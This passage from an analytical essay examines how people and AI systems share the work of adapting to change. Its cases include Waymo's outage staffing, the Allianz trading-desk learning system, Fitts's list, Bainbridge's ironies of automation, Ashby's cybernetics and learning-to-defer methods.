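Wang and Rachev assume that the experts are always right, and suggest adding fatigue to their model. *Who Should Do What?*, a delegation model from 2025, instead accounts for people varying their effort. A coordinator assigns each task to the AI, to a person, or to the AI with a person reviewing. The person finds effort burdensome and adjusts it according to how accurate the AI is. The model's solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing only its own choices.

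*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports evidence that people do adjust in this way. In an online fact-checking experiment, participants made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

Pay can make the problem worse. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a person who makes effort e improves the accuracy of the work to

1 − p(1 − q(e))

where p can be read as the AI's error rate and q(e) as the chance that the person catches an error. If the employer pays only for accurate results, a little more effort earns more only when the AI has made a mistake. Sustaining the same effort then takes about ten times the pay per correct result when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. As the rate approaches zero, the cost has no upper limit. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds that a firm wants at least as much human effort on each project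 as workers choose to give, even when everyone judges the AI's ability correctly.

For a shared shock, the congestion model raises the worry that good reviewers will run out of time, while the delegation model raises the worry that reviewers may have time but have stopped looking closely. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 90% of the AI's errors and a complacent one catches 50%. If the AI's error rate jumps from 1% to 20%, the attentive reviewer lets through errors in 2% of cases and the complacent one in 10%. Reviewers should try harder once they realise that the AI has become worse, but an equilibrium model doesn't show how quickly they will adjust.

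Nothing suggests that Waymo's assistants were careless, and the congestion model fits the power cut much better. Effort would matter, though, if the remedy were to hire more assistants, because they would have little to do most of the time.

### Spare staff

In the invented fleet, handling 2,000 requests an hour would take 67 operators instead of five. On an ordinary day they would be busy 5% of the time, and their skills might fade. Employing them would be expensive, but far cheaper than putting a safety driver in each of the 1,000 cars.

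In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied how many people a remote centre needs when requests arrive in batches. They concluded that such centres were already substantially more efficient than safety drivers. However, each batch in their study comes from a single car, whose software sends several people questions about different things that might happen next. In a power cut, many cars send requests at once, and the centre has to plan for the whole fleet.

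Waymo can move work between its four sites, and assistants who normally help cars in other cities can help with a local emergency. It can't recruit new assistants on the day, because assistants must pass a test for each kind of request. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

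### A safe default

A car can also have a rule for what to do when nobody answers its request for help. It might treat the junction as a four-way stop, or leave the traffic lane and park. Smith stresses that reaching a safe place is different from pausing in a live lane, which a human driver would not do.

Crossing without confirmation removes a check that Waymo once thought necessary. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that this is safe, but Waymo does not say how many of them had an assistant's approval. Even if all 7,000 were made without approval and without an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings, at the 95% confidence level.

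Parking avoids that risk but needs space, and hundreds of cars may be looking for it at once. Waiting also drains the battery. On 4 July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of power in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

### One decision for the whole fleet

Most of the cars requested help with much the same question, so one person could have answered it for all of them. Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark junctions without contacting an assistant. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes the company's director of product management explaining this at the March hearing. An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase.

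In the hypothetical fleet, if 95% of the 2,000 hourly requests concerned unlit traffic lights, one instruction covering all of them would leave 100 requests an hour, which five operators could handle. This is the cheapest of the remedies and probably the most effective against another power cut. The work is divided in a similar way when a car-parts merchant adjusts a forecast and the algorithm does the calculation for each store.

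However, a mistake in a fleet-wide instruction reaches every car. A careful company would limit the instruction to a mapped area, set an expiry time and watch the first few cars that follow it. This approach also works only if staff recognise that the requests have a common cause and the software has a suitable instruction to send. For example, marking an area as blacked out does not help a car with a flat battery.

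The alert still goes off only after requests rise, and news of the emergency may arrive before then. The city's fire and emergency departments recommended connecting their "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software, but Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing.

### Leaving the road earlier

In the invented fleet, 364 cars are waiting if the company stops the fleet after 15 minutes, compared with 800 if it stops the fleet after an hour. Withdrawing a real fleet takes longer, because cars must finish their trips and then cross the same dark junctions to return to their depots. That helps explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service.

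Withdrawing early also has drawbacks. Waymo's checks had worked in smaller outages, so suspending the service at the first dark traffic light would usually be unnecessary. Each unnecessary suspension costs the company fares and leaves people looking for another way home. The more a city relies on robotaxis, the more this loss of transport matters in an emergency.

Waymo acted earlier when a storm approached in November 2026. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and suspended the service at about 11 a.m. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Unlike a storm, the substation fire came without a forecast.

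## A trading desk where people and a learning system teach each other

In most of the cases so far, help goes in one direction, as when a planner corrects a forecast or a score informs a call worker. At the asset manager Allianz Global Investors, traders and a learning system helped each other. The traders set the limits within which the system could act and supplied some of its data, and from February 2021 the system showed them what it had learned. *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm et al., 2023) examines how each side changed.

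### Choosing how to execute an order

The study covers futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a set date. When a portfolio manager orders a purchase or sale, a trader has to carry it out at a good price. A large order can move the market against whoever places it, so traders pass it to an execution algorithm, which uses fixed rules to control the size, timing and price of each trade. The trader had to pick from more than 190 of these algorithms, supplied by outside brokers.

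The desk scores each decision by comparing the price achieved with a benchmark, usually the market price when the order arrived. Traders therefore quickly see how a decision turned out, whereas a hotline worker may never learn what happened to a family.

The system makes the same choice through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and increasingly picks those that have produced the best results. It keeps a table of how well each algorithm has done in each kind of market. It uses only four figures to describe the market: the size of the order relative to what the market can absorb, the gap between buying and selling prices, how much those prices vary, and how often others trade. Traders also read the news, brokers' commentary and social media.

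The traders narrowed the system's options to 22 algorithms and blocked some of these in markets where they agreed those algorithms were unlikely to work. These limits were necessary because the system had few trades to learn from, as a rough calculation shows. If the system sorted each of its four figures into four levels, as its advice display does, there would be 4⁴ = 256 kinds of market and 5,632 combinations of market and algorithm. It had learned from 5,493 of its own trades and about 1,000 of the traders', or little more than one trade per combination. With 190 algorithms there would be over 48,000 combinations.

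People thus decided which options and facts the system would consider, and the system learned within those limits. W. Ross Ashby made the same split between two levels of learning in his theory of adaptation.

### Results before and after the advice

On 19 February 2021, the desk began showing traders the system's advice for each new order. A chart ranked the algorithms by expected performance in the current market and used larger bubbles for estimates based on more trades. Traders could still choose any algorithm.

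| | 1 December to 18 February | 19 February to 16 April |
|---|---|---|
| Business days | 56 | 40 |
| Traders' orders | 988, without advice | 785, with advice |
| System's orders | 1,957 | 1,086 |
| Traders' choices that matched the system's | 5.3% | 34.0% |

The researchers later worked out what the system would have advised in the first period. The traders' choices had been almost unrelated to that advice, which someone picking at random from the system's 22 algorithms would have matched 4.5% of the time.

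Sturm compares the four groups by ranking their orders and does not give each group's average performance. The published statistics are enough to calculate how often a random order from one group would beat a random order from another, counting a tie as half a win. If two groups did not differ, the result would be 50%.

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All orders after the advice began, against all orders before | 52.5% | 0.007 |
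| Traders with advice, against the system in the same weeks | 48.6% | 0.336 |

The desk as a whole did slightly better in the second period, and traders with advice did about as well as the system. Even a small improvement matters because the system alone trades contracts with a face value of about 10 billion euros a month. But the first comparison includes only 3,797 of the 4,816 orders, and Sturm does not explain why the rest are missing.

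The researchers also measured how far each trader departed from the advice:

distance = (best score − chosen score) / (best score − worst score)

The scores are the system's own estimates of how each algorithm will perform. If the best is 6, the worst is 1 and the trader picks an algorithm with a score of 4, the distance is 0.4. Following the advice gives zero. (The thesis prints one minus this quantity, but its results treat zero as following.)

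When traders followed the advice, median performance was 5.3 in the desk's unit of value per contract. When they did not, it was 2.4 in the quarter of orders closest to the advice and about zero in the other three quarters. The correlation between an order's distance from the advice and its performance was weak, at −0.18, but unlikely to be due to chance.

This suggests that traders often departed from the advice without knowing anything useful that the system lacked. But the analysis covers only 561 orders, because it excludes orders where the trader used an algorithm the system could not choose. Traders' wider knowledge might have been most valuable in those excluded orders.

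### What each side did in rare markets

Traders followed the advice less in difficult markets, such as those with volatile prices or few other trades. They explained that the system had plenty of experience in common markets, so its suggestion was a fairly safe alternative to their own habits. Their bonuses depended on performance, which gave them a reason to try it. In rare markets, neither the traders nor the system had much experience, so traders used the chart mainly to see what the firm had already tried and which options nobody had tested.

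This pattern complicates the previous result. If difficult markets bring both worse prices and more departures from the advice, departures will look harmful even when they are not. To check this, the researchers grouped the orders by each of the four market figures separately. At every level of each figure, orders tended to do better when traders followed the advice. Difficulty is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though a market can be difficult in ways that no single figure measures.

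The traders also influenced the system. When the researchers retrained it on the traders' orders, it replaced the algorithm it had recommended most in common markets with another and added two more in certain conditions. It also recommended one algorithm more often even though the traders had passed over that recommendation 65% of the time. Its advice changed more in difficult markets, where traders had tried a greater variety of algorithms and the system had less experience.

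If traders always followed the system's advice, it would learn only from its own choices, and because it mostly repeats what has worked, it would collect little evidence about anything else. Traders who override the advice supply that evidence, so an override that loses money can still be useful, provided that someone records it and retrains the system.

Sturm reports no unprecedented event in these months, and rare markets are not the same as novel change. An invented example shows how such an event might affect the system. Suppose one algorithm has earned an average of 5 over 200 trades and the next best averages 2. Then an exchange changes its rules, and the first algorithm starts to lose 5 on every trade. If the system keeps a plain average of all past results, it will make 86 losing trades before that algorithm's average falls below 2. Traders who have read about the rule change can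 block the algorithm the same day.

### What the before-and-after comparison leaves open

The firm introduced the advice to the whole desk on one date, so easier markets in spring could have produced the same improvement. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed some traders to work without advice during the same weeks.

The mix of orders changed too. From 19 February, the system randomly skipped a third of the orders it would normally have taken, to make its orders and the traders' more comparable. The skipped orders probably went to the traders, which would have made their work in spring different from their work in winter. This could explain some of the rise in matching choices, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 5% to 34%.

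One of the researchers worked as a trader at the firm throughout the study and helped build the system. This gave the researchers access to more than 50,000 log entries, internal meetings and the traders, but it also gave that researcher an interest in the system's success. The study covers only one firm, one kind of learning system and less than five months.

The study establishes that people and a model can change each other's choices in ordinary work. It is much less certain that this exchange made the desk more profitable. Sturm concludes that the traders and the system together outperformed either alone, but the data are too weak to support that. Testing it requires a comparison with the system on its own, and this system was learning from traders' orders throughout.

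### A simulation of shared learning

An earlier study by Sturm and seven co-authors, published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2021, used a simulation to investigate the same kind of exchange across a whole organisation. It extends a model that the organisation theorist James March introduced in 1991. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) sets out the original rules, which work roughly as follows:

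1. Reality is a list of facts, each of which can take one of two values. Every person has a belief about each fact, which may be right, wrong or missing.
2. The organisation has official beliefs of its own, which March called the code. One can think of it as the company manual.
3. At each step, people replace beliefs that differ from the code with the official ones. Each replacement happens with probability p₁.
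4. The code also changes. It looks to the people whose beliefs fit reality better than its own and adopts their majority view on each fact with probability p₂.
5. In some versions, people leave with probability p₃ and newcomers with random beliefs replace them. Facts can also change, with probability p₄, and this is the model's turbulence.

People with a low p₁ are slow to accept the official view. March's followers call this exploration, because differing beliefs survive long enough for the organisation to discover which are right. They call quick acceptance exploitation, because it uses what the organisation already believes.

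The rules contain a trap. Once everyone agrees with the code, nobody's beliefs are better than the code's, so it stops changing. If reality then keeps moving, a set of beliefs that was entirely correct will after t steps be right about an average share of

½ + ½(1 − 2p₄)ᵗ

of the facts. With a 2% chance of change at each step, that is 75% after 17 steps, and it keeps falling towards 50%, no better than guessing. Newcomers help because some of them happen to disagree with the code and be right.

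Sturm and colleagues added machine-learning systems to this organisation. *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning of a human-machine hybrid*, which extends their model, explains that these systems learn from people and on their own, and continually add what they learn to the code. People can also adjust, or "reconfigure", them. The simulations vary how well the systems learn at the start, how readily people accept the code and how intensively people adjust the systems.

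| System's ability at the start | People accept the code quickly | People accept the code slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Adjustment helps, but further adjustment adds less and less | Adjustment helps, and further adjustment adds more and more |
| High | The benefit weakens as adjustment increases | Moderate adjustment helps most, and more than that does harm |

The harm in the last cell probably comes from people who have not accepted the code. Some of their unusual beliefs are valuable, but many are wrong, and frequent adjustment feeds the wrong ones into a system that was already doing well. The same people would do less harm to a weak system and could improve it more. Retail planners do similar damage when their changes add more noise than information.

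Sturm recommends that companies always keep some people in the process and have subject experts help adjust the systems instead of leaving that to the IT department. The advice is sensible, but in most conditions the simulation supports moderate adjustment rather than constant correction.

In turbulent conditions, the simulated organisation learned well only if people explored and the organisation quickly recorded what the best-informed of them believed. The more turbulent the conditions, the more it gained from systems that learned well from the start, because they updated this record quickly. They also reduced the need for drastic measures such as replacing staff to bring in new ideas.

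In the simulation, capable systems reduced the need for people to explore, but at the Allianz trading desk the traders explored while the system mostly relied on what had worked. The difference may be because the Allianz system could not try the other 168 or more algorithms, however good it was at learning.

The simulated turbulence is also milder than the closure of the bus company's factory. Facts change value, but the list of facts stays the same, so the organisation already has a category for everything that happens. More importantly, the simulation's rules immediately identify the people whose beliefs fit reality best. After a real shock, a manager has to decide whether to believe a driver who says the factory has closed or a colleague who thinks the ticket reader is broken, usually before there is enough evidence to tell who is right.

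### Whether the person or the machine should go first

The traders and the system at Allianz worked in parallel, but in many jobs one side starts and the other continues. Often the AI generates many options and a person chooses among them. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, built a model in which the reverse order can work better.

A task in their model is a chain of decisions, each either good (1) or poor (0), and performance is the share of good ones. The quality of each decision depends on the K decisions before it. The next decision is good if their weighted average is at least one half:

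(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) ≥ ½

Here x₁ is the oldest decision and x_K the newest. Uniform memory, which represents the machine, weights all decisions equally. Recency-weighted memory, which represents the person, gives them weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to K, so the newest decision counts most. Whoever goes second starts with some of the first one's decisions as its history.

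The two memories can draw opposite conclusions from the same five decisions:

| Inherited decisions, oldest first | Average with uniform memory | Average with recency-weighted memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.60, so the next is good | 0.40, so the next is poor |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40, so the next is poor | 0.60, so the next is good |

A machine with uniform memory continues the success or failure of the person who made the first decisions. If at least half of the decisions in its window are good, it makes another good one. That decision replaces the oldest, so the number of good decisions in the window cannot fall, and the next decision is good too. By the same reasoning, if fewer than half are good, the machine keeps making bad decisions indefinitely.

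In Sen and Jakkaraju's simulations, the best results came from a machine that followed a person who had started well. When the machine went first, it produced more than 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the person used, even in a favourable range of settings. When the person had started badly, a machine that ignored the past and decided at random did better than one with uniform memory, because random decisions are right half the time, which is better than repeating a failure.

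Part of this ranking is built into the comparison, which selects cases in which the person began well but does not require the same of the machine. The printed rule also does not produce some of the behaviour that Sen and Jakkaraju describe. They write that recency-weighted memory is more volatile and escapes from poor runs more easily, but under their formula it locks in just as firmly. The newest decision gets the largest weight, so the weighted average never falls after a good decision or rises after a poor one. The memories differ only in how they respond to a mixed start. Any later reversals in the simulations must come from something other than this rule.

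Sen and Jakkaraju also tried the idea on real data, predicting how share prices respond when companies announce mergers and acquisitions. They fitted models to 16,930 deals from 2008 to 2013 and tested them on another 16,930 from 2014 to 2020. In the expert-first version, they chose five deal characteristics from theory and had the machine fit a model to each combination of three, ten models in all. In the machine-first version, the machine searched seven variables and all 21 of their pairings, and a statistical filter replaced the person who would choose among the results. A third version used everything without selection.

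| Version | Average increase in error over simply predicting the past mean |
|---|---|
| Expert first | 0.17% |
| Machine first, then a filter | 0.19% |
| No selection | 0.28% |

Nine of the ten expert-first models beat the machine-first one, but only three of the differences were statistically significant, and every model did worse than a forecast of the past mean. No experts or managers took part as subjects. The expert-first models were smaller, and small models are less likely to fit chance patterns. Giving the machine three random variables would show how much the expert's choice contributed.

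Nothing outside the chain of decisions changes in this model, so it does not establish who should go first after a novel change. The arithmetic still applies to any system that carries its starting point forward. If a planner lowers the bus forecast before the software extends it to the rest of the year, a correct change improves the forecast for every later week, while a change based on a false rumour about the factory makes the forecast wrong for every later week.

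Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that they assumed the two kinds of memory and did not measure them in people or AI. They add that current AI systems do not update by taking equal-weight averages. Many models that learn continuously discount older data at every step, so their memory is closer to the kind that Sen and Jakkaraju assign to people. Farman compared each spring's ozone readings with a record going back to 1957, which is closer to the kind they assign to machines.

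## How to divide the work of adapting

At the Allianz desk, traders decided which algorithms the system could use, and the system picked one for each order. That works as long as the permitted algorithms suit the market. If they no longer do, someone has to notice, find out why, limit the losses, change the system and confirm that the change worked. These five steps form the adaptation loop, and an organisation can assign each step to different people or software.

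| Step | Question | Example at the bus company |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Has something changed? | Passenger numbers stay low for a second week |
| Interpret | What changed, and will it last? | A planner phones the factory |
| Respond | What should we do today? | The planner lowers the forecast by hand |
| Update | How should the model change? | An engineer adds an input for whether the factory is open |
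| Check | Did the change work? | The company compares the new forecasts with the counts |

Doing one step well doesn't make up for missing another. Allegheny County's call workers responded sensibly to individual wrong scores, but apparently nobody realised that a single fault had caused them. Waymo knew about the power cut hours before it understood how so many dark traffic lights would affect its remote assistants. Asking who should take each step is therefore more useful than asking whether people or models adapt better overall.

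### Fitts's list

An old answer is to give each task to whichever side does it better. Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) listed the strengths of people and machines in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report on the future of American air traffic control.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, with great and precise force |
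| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

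On this basis, software should make the bus company's daily forecasts, and a planner should interpret unfamiliar changes and improvise a response. The psychologists valued human flexibility because they expected a well-trained operator to cope with a unique, unforeseen problem, whereas a machine could use only the solutions its designer had built in.

Fitts and colleagues preferred to have equipment check people rather than have people sit and watch equipment. For example, equipment could stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. People watching machines become bored and inattentive when little happens, and someone who has not followed the traffic cannot make good decisions when the equipment fails.

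### Why a list of strengths is not enough

Part of the Fitts list is out of date. In 1951 nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively. De Winter and Dodou (2011) acknowledge in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that machine learning does this whenever it derives a general rule from examples. The original report warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build.

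Updating the entries would not solve a deeper problem. Once someone can describe a task exactly, an engineer can build a machine to do it, so people keep only the tasks that nobody has described that way. Fitts made much the same point in 1962, and by then he considered his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

According to de Winter and Dodou, Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in 2002 and rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, because automating part of a job changes what the person is good and bad at, often in ways nobody expected. The grocery planners who counted discounts twice are an example. A planner forecasting by hand could not make that mistake, because there would be no software that might already have included the discount.

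Dekker and Woods advised designers to stop asking who does what and to make automation a good "team player". De Winter and Dodou reply that such advice doesn't tell an engineer whether to automate a particular task. I think both sides are partly right. The bus company has to assign the forecast to a person or a machine, and Fitts's comparison gives a reasonable first guess. But the company should compare whole arrangements, including the extra work each one creates, and not just how well the person and the machine each do the old task.

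### Losing practice for the rare case

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) examined the work left to people after automation. In many industrial plants, automatic controls ran the process in normal conditions and an operator took over when something went wrong. Designers often chose this arrangement because they considered operators unreliable, but it left operators with the tasks that designers did not know how to automate.

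Such an operator's manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator may overcorrect like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall, and people acquire it properly only by using it and seeing the results. The operator also no longer has an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

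Watching for the emergency is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An automatic alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

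Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Forecasting software that updates itself can hide a change in a similar way. Suppose the bus forecast moves 10% of the way towards the actual count each day. After the factory closes, the count is one standard deviation below the forecast on the first day, then 0.9, then 0.81. Without chance variation, the total on the control chart described earlier, with an allowance of 0.5, would rise to only about 1.7 after seven days and then fall. The alarm threshold is 5, so the alarm might never sound, whereas with a fixed forecast it would sound after about ten days. The forecast gradually becomes accurate again, but nobody learns that the factory has closed. To avoid this, the company can also compare the counts with a frozen copy of the forecast.

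Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, having them practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies for working out what is wrong. The most successful automation may require the most training, because its operators get the least practice on the job.

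Bainbridge drew on studies of plant operators and pilots, and did not measure how quickly forecasters or doctors would lose skill. The concern about losing skill still seems justified for them, and De-Arteaga and colleagues raised a similar one about staff hired after the hotline began using the risk score.

### Ashby on how many responses a regulator needs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby studied regulation in general, whether by an animal, a person or a machine. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), sets a limit on what any regulator can achieve:

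number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Suppose eight kinds of disturbance can affect a bus line, and the company can respond only by running the normal timetable or a reduced one. The law applies when different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. Each outcome can then occur at most twice, once under each timetable, so the eight disturbances produce at least four outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the company will fail for at least six of the eight disturbances. It would need eight responses to succeed for all of them.

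The assumption that each disturbance needs its own response is often too strict. A reduced timetable, for example, may suit both a factory closure and a school holiday. But having enough responses does not help a company that cannot tell which disturbance has occurred. If it mistakes a closed factory for a broken ticket reader, it will choose the wrong response.

People can invent new responses, but their time is limited, as Waymo's assistants discovered when hundreds of cars needed help at once.

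### Ultrastability and the two loops

Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) explains how a system can adapt to conditions that its designer did not foresee. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. It has a fast loop, which reacts to disturbances using fixed settings, and a slow loop, which acts only when a vital quantity, such as an animal's body temperature, goes outside safe limits. The slow loop then keeps changing the fast loop's settings until the quantity is back within those limits.

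Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that worked this way. It had four connected units, each with 25 possible settings, giving 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a unit went outside its limits, it switched to another setting at random.

One way to divide the work is to have the model adapt quickly and people adapt more slowly. The Allianz desk works roughly this way, with the traders setting the system's limits. A bus company could do the same, with software forecasting every day and a planner changing the model's inputs when its errors become too large.

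But people often work in the fast loop too. Hotline workers, for example, decide how to handle each call using what the caller has just told them. Software can also run the slow loop, for instance by retraining a model or switching to a stored one whenever errors pass a threshold.

Ashby's slow loop acts only after a vital quantity has gone outside its limits, but a planner who hears about a closure in advance can act before that happens. The planner also has a reason for choosing a particular change. The homeostat tried settings blindly, which is acceptable only if failed attempts do little harm.

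Distinguishing the two loops is still useful, because changing one forecast requires different evidence from changing how the model makes forecasts. But who should make either change depends on who gets the necessary information in time and how much damage a wrong change would do before someone corrected it.

### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have tried to use data to find the best way to divide decisions between people and models. The simplest method sends a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is low. This wastes the person's time on cases that are equally hard for people. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, which also accounts for how likely the person is to be right.

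According to Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, the system learns by minimising this total over its training cases:

Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × (model's loss on case i) + sᵢ × (person's loss on case i + γ)]

Here sᵢ is 1 if the system defers case i to the person and 0 if the model decides. The person's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's loss increases as the probability it gave to the correct answer decreases, and γ is a fixed penalty for using the person's time.

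In a simplified example, an error by either side counts as a loss of 1, and deferring to the person adds a loss of γ = 0.05. If the model and the person each have a 45% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 0.45 if the model decides and 0.50 if it defers, so the model should decide even though it is very unsure. If the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the person only 5%, deferring reduces the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.10, so the person should decide.

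Madras and colleagues trained two neural networks together, one to make predictions and the other to decide whether the first network or a person handles each case. The predicting network can then specialize in the cases it keeps, without learning to handle the rest. This improves the team's results while everything works as planned, but if staff are suddenly unavailable, the network may be useless on the cases they would have handled.

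Leitão and colleagues describe other practical obstacles, using online fraud as their example. The method needs a human judgment on every training case, but fraud analysts may review only about 5% of purchases, and those are the hardest ones. The method also doesn't account for how many cases the analysts can handle. When fraud patterns change, the company can't simply retrain the system on its own recent decisions, because no human judged the cases that the model handled.

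Novel change creates a further problem because the system used the same past data as the model to learn where the model was reliable. If the bus forecast was reliable on dry Tuesdays before the factory closed, the system will keep leaving those days to the model afterwards.

### A check for unfamiliar cases

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extended deferral to choices of action, such as which price to offer a customer. Records show only the result of the action taken, not what would have happened under another. The method compensates by giving more weight to the results of rare choices. For example, if staff offered a discount to one in five similar customers, each of those results can count five times.

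They also added a check for conditions that differ from the training data. It compares the inputs of each new case with those of past cases and sends unfamiliar cases straight to a person. They used a small set of results from after the change to set how unfamiliar a case must be before it goes to a person.

The table shows total rewards under this kind of shift, so higher is better, but figures can only be compared within a row. In the digit tests, the algorithm was trained on one set of images and tested on another.

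| Test | People alone | Algorithm alone | Deferral | Deferral with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, mild shift | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| Simulation, severe shift | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |
| Digits, from street photographs to handwriting | 34,835 | 30,098 | 35,109 | 35,120 |
| Digits, from handwriting to street photographs | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
| Labelling scientific text | 425 | 347 | 327 | 425 |

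The check made little difference when the shift was mild. In the severe simulation, it raised the reward by 12% compared with ordinary deferral, and the team did better than people or the model alone. In the last two tests, ordinary deferral did far worse than people alone. The system with the check avoided this loss by sending every case to people, so it matched their performance but did not achieve complementarity.

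The tests in the first four rows also used simulated people, and Gao and colleagues assumed that the shift did not make them less accurate, which is much of what one would want to test. The text test used real people's labels, but the researchers created the shift themselves by choosing which texts to train on.

More importantly for novel change, the check uses only inputs. It can catch virtual drift, such as a kind of image new to the algorithm, but it would miss the factory's closure, because the weather, weekday and school calendar are all familiar. Setting the check also requires some results from after the change. And if it sends every case to people, they may have far more work than they can handle.

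### Describing possible changes in advance

People who know what changes could happen can help with monitoring before those changes occur. In *Expert Monitoring*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) propose a way to collect this knowledge and use it when data start to look unusual.

One example is an online shop that uses a model to predict which customers will leave. It may take months to learn who has left, so the shop monitors the model's inputs in the meantime. If the shop advertises to young people, its customers become younger, but the model still works. If a competitor advertises to young people, the shop's own young customers visit fewer pages and may soon leave, and the model's predictions become wrong. An input monitor raises an alarm in both cases, without showing which change matters. The engineer on duty may not know either, since engineers often look after models that other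 teams built.

Leest and colleagues propose that engineers interview staff in marketing, product development and other departments about events that could disrupt the model. For each event, these experts estimate how the inputs would change and how sure they are. For example, they might expect the average customer age to be 18, give or take a year. They also record how likely the event is, how long it would last and, if they wish, what to do about it.

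When the monitor detects a shift, software calculates a Bayes factor for each scenario, which is the probability of the new data under that scenario divided by their probability if nothing has changed. A factor of 5 means the data are five times as likely under the scenario. The system then shows the engineer the ranked scenarios or, if the top one's factor is high enough, automatically carries out the response for it.

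An automatic response needs more caution than that rule provides. Suppose passenger numbers fall, and a factory closure has a factor of 50 while a broken ticket reader has one of 40. Both are well above 5, but the data hardly favour one over the other. The system should act alone only if the best scenario's factor is also clearly higher than the second best's.

So far, Leest and colleagues have tested the idea only on simulated events. Identification was most accurate when the experts' estimates were close to the truth and confident. It could also succeed with poor estimates if the experts had admitted how unsure they were. It is not yet known whether real experts can provide good enough estimates.

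The method can recognise an event missing from the training data if someone has thought of it. For example, drivers who remember the last strike could describe its effects to a company with only three years of counts. Each scenario also adds a prepared response, which helps meet Ashby's requirement. But software may match an event that nobody imagined to the wrong scenario, so a planner should treat even a good match as a suggestion to investigate.

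### Today's division of work and tomorrow's skills

A division of work that performs best this year may leave people or models less capable next year. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, distinguishes what a manager can change quickly, such as who makes a decision, from the skills and habits that develop as a result. A manager can give a task back to a person in a day, but the person may need far longer to relearn it.

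Heydari cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat interface did better than the control group while they had it, but worse once it was taken away. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this loss.

A manager should switch to a new arrangement if

immediate gain + γ × (change in future value) > cost of switching

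where γ is a number below 1 that gives the future less weight. Suppose that letting software make every forecast saves 4 units now but weakens the planner's skills, at an expected future cost of 5. With γ at 0.9, the total is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so the company should keep the planner involved even if switching is free. Estimating the future cost is the hard part, and the formula does not help with that.

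The usual comparisons of a person's scores with and without AI can hide a decline in both. If the score with AI falls from 90 to 85 while the score without it falls from 80 to 70, the apparent benefit of the AI grows from 10 points to 15. Heydari recommends reporting both scores as well as the gap.

Heydari also built a model of how to use scarce reviewing time. Each case has three stages that must all be done correctly, and a separate AI handles each one. Four cases arrive each period, but a specialist has time to review only one stage of one case. A review may correct an error, improve the specialist's skill and provide feedback that improves the AI.

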